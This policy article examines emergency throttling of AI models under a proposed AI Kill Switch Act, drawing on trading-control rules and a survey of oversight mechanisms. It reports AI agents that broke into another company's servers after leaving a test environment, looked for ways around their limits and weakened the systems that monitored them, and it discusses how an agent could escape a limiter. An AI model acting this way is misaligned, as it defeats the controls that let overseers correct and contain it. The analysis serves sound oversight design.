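Both figures are at least easy to check, and they exempt small companies, which would find the duties hardest to afford. Bhargava still expects some opposition because the controls are costly and difficult to build. Revenue makes some sense as a measure for a throttling rule, since slowing a service achieves most when many people use it. It makes less sense for a danger that comes from one capable agent. CISA could add a test based on capabilities when it updates the definitions.

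### Why exclude testing?

The bill exempts anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately provoke a model to find its faults. O'Grady objects that this leaves out exactly the kind of event that alarmed lawmakers. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) partly explains the exemption by noting that the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. But when the sponsors introduced the bill ten days later, they cited the incident and still kept the exemption.

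An exemption for testing makes sense because testers often try to make a model hide its abilities or resist shutdown. Without the exemption, each success would be a covered incident, and companies might test less, or less honestly.

The testing exemption may also be narrower than critics assume. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI's agents had left any such environment once they were running commands on another company's servers. OpenAI could argue that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting only activity that stays inside the test. The bill would then cover an escaped agent, but it would still exclude models that a company has never offered to customers.

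### Free speech

Restricting who may use a model can also raise a constitutional question, because the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that freedom of expression requires access to the best AI tools. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish the principle that "code is speech". EFF sees the same concerns in efforts to restrict AI models.

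The encryption cases were about publishing code, but a company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't publish it. Its claim to free-speech protection therefore rests more on the model's answers and on users' interest in reading them. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, that the company's chatbot output was speech.

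Export rules exempt widely published software, and US sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. According to Harvard Law Review, both exemptions reflect First Amendment values of free access to information, and Anthropic could plausibly rely on the one for published software. Legion Legaltech, the customer that sued over the June order, relied partly on the exemption for informational materials, according to War on the Rocks.

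If the First Amendment does apply, the type of restriction matters a great deal, because courts are usually more tolerant of rules that don't depend on what people say. A cap that slows every user equally, or a cut in hardware, would therefore be fairly easy to defend in an emergency. Blocking answers about one subject does depend on content, so a court would probably demand a much stronger justification. Suspending a "pattern of use" could fall into either category, depending on whether the pattern is defined by volume, such as 10,000 requests an hour, or by subject, such as questions about software flaws.

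Governments can also defend access restrictions on grounds of national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but treated the law as content-neutral, and accepted the government's concern about a foreign adversary collecting Americans' data. Congress passed that law and gave TikTok months to comply, whereas an order under the AI Kill Switch Act could take effect immediately, on one official's decision, with no fixed end. A court would probably look closely at whether a milder measure would have worked. The government would have a stronger case if it had tried throttling first or could explain why throttling wouldn't have worked.

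## How a throttling rule could be written and checked

An enforceable throttling rule has to specify the quantity limited, the baseline, the users, models and machines covered, and the time allowed. It also has to specify who is exempt, who can trigger the limit and when it ends. An order to "cut inference by half" leaves all of this open. A company could obey it while changing almost nothing, or while shutting out a hospital, and an inspector would have no grounds to object in either case.

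### What "cut inference by half" leaves open

A rule that limits "inference" has to say whether it means requests, tokens, agents' actions or chips, and a rule about tokens also has to say which tokens count. Ansari found that all four vendors surveyed record reused input and hidden reasoning tokens separately, so a rule can name each kind. If the rule capped only the total number of tokens, a company could comply by having the model re-read less stored text while writing as much as before.

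The baseline matters as much as the percentage. Actual use is a better starting point than published limits, but it changes through the day. Suppose a model writes 8 billion tokens between 3 and 4 p.m. on a typical Tuesday, 2 billion between 3 and 4 a.m., and 5 billion an hour on average. A cap of half the average, 2.5 billion, would cut the afternoon's output by 69% and leave the night's unchanged. A cap of half the normal amount for each hour would cut both by 50%. The baseline period also has to end before the trouble starts. If rogue agents had already doubled the traffic, a cap of half of current use would still allow the normal amount.

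The phrase doesn't identify the model either. A company could move customers to a slightly changed version, or to a batch queue with its own limits. It could also slow the businesses that buy access to the model while leaving its own chatbot at full speed, which would hurt its competitors more than it would hinder attackers.

A throttling rule needs a deadline to distinguish a slow response from a refusal. Anthropic took a few hours to cut off Fable after the June order arrived, but the government hadn't set a standard for whether that was prompt. The rule also has to cover work in progress, because an agent stopped between two steps can leave a database with only some of its data moved.

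Exempting some customers from a cap leaves less capacity for everyone else. If essential services normally account for 10% of use and keep all of it under a 50% cap, the other customers share 40 of their usual 90 units, or 44%. If the exempt group grows to 40% of normal use, the others share 10 of their usual 60, or 17%. Every company would want the exemption, so the rule needs to limit the exempt group's share of use.

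Finally, "cut inference by half" does not specify who may order the cut, on what evidence, or for how long. A throttle without an end date can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### A specimen requirement

The wording below is an illustration with invented numbers. It does not come from any law or bill.

1. **Quantity.** While an order is in force, the provider shall keep the named model at or below 50% of its baseline in every hour. This applies separately to tokens read (including reused text), tokens written (including hidden reasoning) and actions by agents that the provider hosts. No five-minute period may use more than a tenth of the hour's allowance.
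2. **Baseline.** The baseline is the median for the same hour of the week over the four weeks before the first known sign of the incident. For a newer model, the order shall state a number.
3. **Scope.** The cap covers every version derived from the named model, every queue and speed setting, the provider's own products and its internal use. Every other company that hosts the model shall apply the same percentage to its own baseline. The provider and hosts shall treat customers equally, except for those that the order names or exempts.
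4. **Time.** The provider shall reach the cap within 30 minutes of receiving the order, and other hosts within 60. Requests already running may finish. Hosted agents have ten more minutes to reach a safe stopping point.
5. **Exemptions.** Essential services that the agency registered in advance keep their normal rate, up to 10% of the baseline in total. Their use counts towards the cap. The provider may still suspend an exempt account that shows signs of misuse.
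6. **Trigger.** The provider's head of safety may start a throttle at any time. The agency may order one after a written finding that names the danger and explains why a narrower measure would not be enough.
7. **End.** The order expires after 72 hours unless the agency renews it with a new finding. The provider shall then restore normal service in equal steps over four hours.

On the Tuesday afternoon in the example, the model could write 4 billion tokens between 3 and 4 p.m. If exempt services used 600 million, other customers would share the remaining 3.4 billion, which is 46% of their usual 7.4 billion. An inspector could check this with only the hourly totals and the register.

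The five-minute limit deals with the burst allowance in a token bucket. The provision for new models matters because Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the June order arrived. With the expiry date, Commerce would have had to justify that order again five times over its 18 days.

Several of the numbers are disputable. A 50% cut may be far too weak against agents that need only a few thousand steps, and 30 minutes may be too long. A legislature could therefore fix the seven headings in law and let the agency set most of the values. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari draws a similar lesson from anti-money-laundering rules, under which regulators adjust reporting thresholds over time.

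### How financial markets separate slowing from stopping

Regulators already require throttles in financial trading, where programs place orders far faster than people can follow. Two EU regulations cover the firms that run these programs and the exchanges and other venues where they trade.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have both throttles and a way to stop trading, and covers them in separate articles. Article 15 requires limits on how many messages a firm sends about its orders, along with "repeated automated execution throttles", which count how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of runs, the system turns itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Article 12 requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all orders that haven't yet gone through. The AI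 Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would leave most throttling to the regulator's discretion.

Article 12 also requires firms to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order. Without that record, a firm would have to cancel all orders or none, much as Anthropic could only cut off all users in June.

The rules for trading venues in EU Delegated Regulation 2017/584 are closer to what an AI provider would need. Under Article 18, a venue must limit how many orders each member sends per second and have its own kill function. Its throttling policy must set the number of orders allowed over defined intervals, treat members equally unless the throttle targets particular ones, and explain what happens after throttling. The venue must publish this policy but may keep the exact number of orders secret. An AI rule could do the same, since an attacker who knew the exact limit could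 stay just below it.

Article 12 of the same regulation requires venues to operate throttling limits and monitor orders in real time, with alerts within five seconds. Article 9 requires members to test their connection to the venue, including how it handles throttles, before they first use it or change it substantially. Probably few AI customers have tested how their software behaves when a provider suddenly halves their limit.

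### How well the trading controls work

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten trading firms. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but at some firms nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, compliance staff understood them poorly, or tests covered too few situations. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal assurances of improvement from two firms.

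The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reached a similar conclusion. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust. ESMA followed up with guidance in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA treats "hard" blocks, which stop an order automatically, as mandatory and strongly recommends adding "soft" blocks, which only warn the trader.

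A trading error at Citigroup shows why the difference matters. On May 2, 2022, a trader in its London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, the system produced 711 alerts in one pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled. Sixty-five of the alerts were hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks that the trader could override without reading them all.

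The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order, according to the FCA, which fined the business about £27.8 million. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion of shares had been sold, less than 1% of what had got past the blocks. The cancellation was useful because gradual selling had left most of the order unsold. This is good evidence for having both a throttle and a stop, and a reason to be wary of caps that staff can dismiss with a click.

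Even so, Nordic share prices crashed briefly the same day, and Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* reports that ESMA began its review of trading controls in response to the crash.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A firm can cancel an order to sell shares while it waits in a queue, but an agent's command to delete a file usually takes effect before anyone can cancel it. Each order also includes a price and size, so the firm can cap the money at risk directly, whereas a token count doesn't measure what is at stake.

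A trading firm also has its own reason to want limits, because it can lose money when a program goes wrong. An AI provider loses revenue when it throttles a model, and much of the harm from not throttling may fall on other people. Trading venues must be able to handle twice the highest message rate of the past five years, but an AI provider would need an enormous number of idle chips to keep that much spare capacity. OpenAI's agents also looked for ways around their limits during the Hugging Face incident, which ordinary trading programs don't do.

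### Which controls AI companies already have

Ansari's paper is the most systematic attempt so far to identify the controls a regulator could require on a running model. It lists 20 mechanisms and sorts them into monitoring (recording what a system does), verification (giving others reason to trust the record) and enforcement (limiting what the system can do).

Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale, using academic papers and the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS as it stood on May 22, 2026. A mechanism counts as "currently deployable" if at least one major provider uses the underlying technology in its commercial service. The other ratings are near-term (two to three years), requires research and development (five to ten years) and speculative. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Ansari rated 15 of the 20 mechanisms as currently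 deployable.

| Category | Deployable now | Not yet deployable |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Token counts for each request; separate counts of reused and reasoning tokens; records of the region that served a request; account identity and request tracing | Classifying work by which parts of a model are active (near-term); energy use per request (speculative) |
| Verification | Signed records of tool calls; reports of capability tests; logs of retrieved sources; visible reasoning or summaries of it | Proof from secure hardware of what ran (near-term); mathematical proof of how a model produced an answer (research); a hardware certificate for each answer (research) |
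| Enforcement | Access control; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; isolated environments for tools; an off-switch | None |

The enforcement row is complete but the other two rows have gaps, so a regulator could order a throttle today more easily than it could prove that a company had obeyed.

The paper then tests each mechanism against 12 kinds of opponent, which combine four roles (the developer, the company running the model, its users, and people who retrain it) with low, medium or high resources. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but none is adequate against a state that runs a model on its own machines.

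Rate limiting does comparatively well. Ansari rates it adequate against users and operators with few resources, partly effective against stronger ones, and irrelevant to developers and retrainers. Against a state running its own copy of the model, Ansari rates the off-switch inadequate but rate limiting partly effective, arguing that the state would still have to go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous, since a government with enough chips and a copy of the weights wouldn't need anyone's platform.

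Ansari also asks who could use each mechanism. Rate limits and off-switches are main tools for a national regulator and for cloud companies that host other developers' models, but secondary ones in international agreements and industry self-regulation. A treaty can harmonise limits between countries, but each provider still has to apply them under its own country's law.

The ratings deserve some caution. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness and agreed exactly on five. The agreement score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, but a different way of calculating it gives 0.53. Nobody checked the ratings of how the mechanisms fare against the 12 opponents, and those ratings matter more for an emergency rule. The vendors' documents are also long (AWS's guide is about 4,800 pages), and Ansari searched them by keyword instead of reading them in full.

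This casts little doubt on the finding that rate limits exist. But the specimen rule depends on a cap on a model's total use that includes protected customers, and the phrase "currently deployable" doesn't establish that any provider has such a cap.

### Checking whether a company obeyed

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow audits, telemetry and on-site inspections after an emergency order, but each can show only part of what happened.

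| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Tokens per hour, by account | Traffic the company leaves out | Vendors already record tokens for each request |
| Inspectors' test accounts | Whether ordinary customers face the new limit | The model's total output | Possible now |
| Power meters | Whether a site is using less electricity | Which model used it | Meters exist, but vendors don't report energy per request |
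| On-site inspection | Settings, number of copies, who can change them | Changes after inspectors leave | Familiar from other industries |
| Practice drills | Whether the cut works, how fast, and who loses service | Problems the drill didn't include | Required for trading systems, but not generally for AI |
| Secure-hardware records | Which software and model ran on a chip | Chips that don't report | Two to three years, in Ansari's estimate |
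| Limits built into chips | Little unless they also keep records, but they could hold down computing if an operator refuses | Which model to slow | Still proposals |

Inspectors could naturally start with the provider's logs. Providers return a token count with each answer and bill by those counts, so a dishonest provider would have to hide usage from the regulator while still charging customers for it. Inspectors could ask customers for their copies of the counts and compare them with the log. If a provider had left 5% of its customers out of the log, a random sample of 50 customers would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance.

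Trading regulators rely on the same principle. Article 17 of the rules for trading firms requires them to compare their logs with records from venues and brokers. For AI, the method fails when no second party has records to compare. A company's internal agents, the kind that broke into Hugging Face, don't receive bills. To check internal use, a regulator would need records from the hardware or from an outside cloud company.

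With **independent meters**, inspectors wouldn't have to rely on the provider's word. Electricity is the easiest thing to meter, but the data-centre trials showed that it is only a rough guide to a model's work. A meter could still expose a crude lie. If a provider reported halving a model's work while every site that ran it drew the same power as before, inspectors would have good reason to ask how the provider was using the chips.

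Inspections work best when the company already keeps systems separate and documents them. *Baseline Security Controls*, a list of precautions recommended by the US research organisation RAND, includes giving each application its own access token, watching for misuse, and regularly auditing how people and programs use internal models. Separate tokens would also let a provider slow one faulty application without slowing the customer's other work.

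Drills can provide information that isn't available from documents. A useful drill would measure the time between the order and the cap taking effect, how far use exceeded the cap, how many requests from exempt customers failed, and how long recovery took. The EU requires trading firms to test their emergency arrangements every year, including how they shut a system down. At trading venues, someone independent of the function under review must carry out the stress tests.

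A company could start by throttling 2% of its traffic for ten minutes, much as some firms in the FCA's review sent small pilot trades to test new algorithms. But a small drill can't show what happens when every customer's software retries at once, so the company would eventually need to test the whole service, perhaps at a quiet hour and with advance notice.

Penalizing companies for failed drills would tempt them to design easy ones. Aviation regulators face the same problem with accident reports, and Ansari recommends their solution of separating reporting from liability and using independent investigators. A throttling law could fine companies for skipping a drill or hiding its result, but not for finding a fault and fixing it.

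**Controls in chips** could eventually provide evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100 and B200, can already run software in a protected area and produce a signed record of what ran there, a process called attestation. Ansari found that none of the four vendors offers attestation through its ordinary model service. A signed record would help establish that a company hadn't secretly swapped one model for another, but it would establish the total amount of work only if every chip reported, because a chip outside the system leaves no record.

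A stronger proposal would let someone outside the company slow a chip or turn it off remotely. Ansari describes this as the hardware counterpart of a rate limit. It could work even if the operator refused to cooperate, but it would slow everything on the chip, including unrelated models. It would also be a serious target for attackers, who could use it to disable a country's data centres.

For a first rule, checking a company's logs against its customers' records and running regular drills would be enough to catch most failures if the company was trying to comply. These checks would be much weaker against a company determined to cheat, particularly in the internal use of its models.

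### Keeping the limit out of the model's reach

A limit isn't binding if the model can change it. A counter at the gateway can enforce a limit of ten actions an hour whatever the model writes, as long as the model can't alter the counter, while an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it.

Ansari classifies controls by where they operate. Training can incline a model to behave in a certain way, but anyone who can retrain the weights can remove that inclination. Controls in the software that runs an agent don't depend on the weights, though someone who controls that software can switch them off. Rate limits and account suspensions operate even further from the weights, at the provider, and survive retraining unless the attacker also controls the provider's platform.

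Agents that work inside an AI company may nearly have that control, because they write and run code on its systems. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its own agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. A company can no longer assume that a limiter is outside a model's reach just because it is separate from the model.

The trading rules require a risk function that doesn't answer to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. Firms must also restrict and monitor the people with critical access to their systems. An AI company could likewise keep the limiter under separate credentials that no agent holds, and require two named people to raise a cap. The company might let an automated system lower a cap in an emergency, but only to a set floor, because an intruder could otherwise use that system to cause an outage.

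The limiter also needs a safe fallback for when it loses contact with the token counter. It could hold the last approved cap and alert someone outside the team running the model. Otherwise an agent could escape the limit by breaking the counter. For similar reasons, the throttled model shouldn't decide which requests count as essential or be the only system that reviews the logs.

### Resold and downloadable models

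When several companies host a model, an order that binds only its developer doesn't limit use through the other hosts. The specimen rule requires each host to apply the cap to its own baseline. If the developer normally handles 6 billion tokens an hour and two cloud companies handle 3 billion and 1 billion, their caps are 3 billion, 1.5 billion and 500 million. The combined limit is 5 billion, half the normal total, even if customers switch hosts, and no host needs to see another's traffic.

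A new host has no baseline, so it would need an allowance of zero until the agency set one. Developers would also have to keep an up-to-date list of every company permitted to run the model, because the agency otherwise couldn't know whom to notify.

Cloud companies are well placed to comply. Ansari counts ten of the 20 mechanisms as main levers for them, more than for a national regulator, because they can act on every request that passes through their systems. They sometimes add their own controls to another developer's model. Google's cloud screens images that customers send to Anthropic's models for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters. It also keeps prompts and answers for 60 days for certain advanced models, including Claude Fable, whatever the developer's policy. Such logs could give inspectors a second record, which they lack when a developer hosts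 a model alone.

Overlapping controls can also cause confusion. If the developer and the cloud company each halve the same customer's limit, the customer is left with a quarter of the original limit. The order should therefore make one company responsible for each route, normally the one that operates the gateway.

For a model that anyone can download, the rule can apply only to companies that host it for others, so it can't set a meaningful total. A limit written into the model's software would do little to restrict private copies, since users could remove it. Ansari concludes that only hardware controls could restrict such copies, and those would have to be built into the chips before the emergency.

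A regulator's best opportunity to act therefore comes before the developer releases the weights. The law could require the developer to show which dangers it would rely on a throttle to contain, and how it would contain them without one. If the developer's safety plan for the hosted version depended on slowing the model in an emergency, the same plan couldn't justify publishing the weights.
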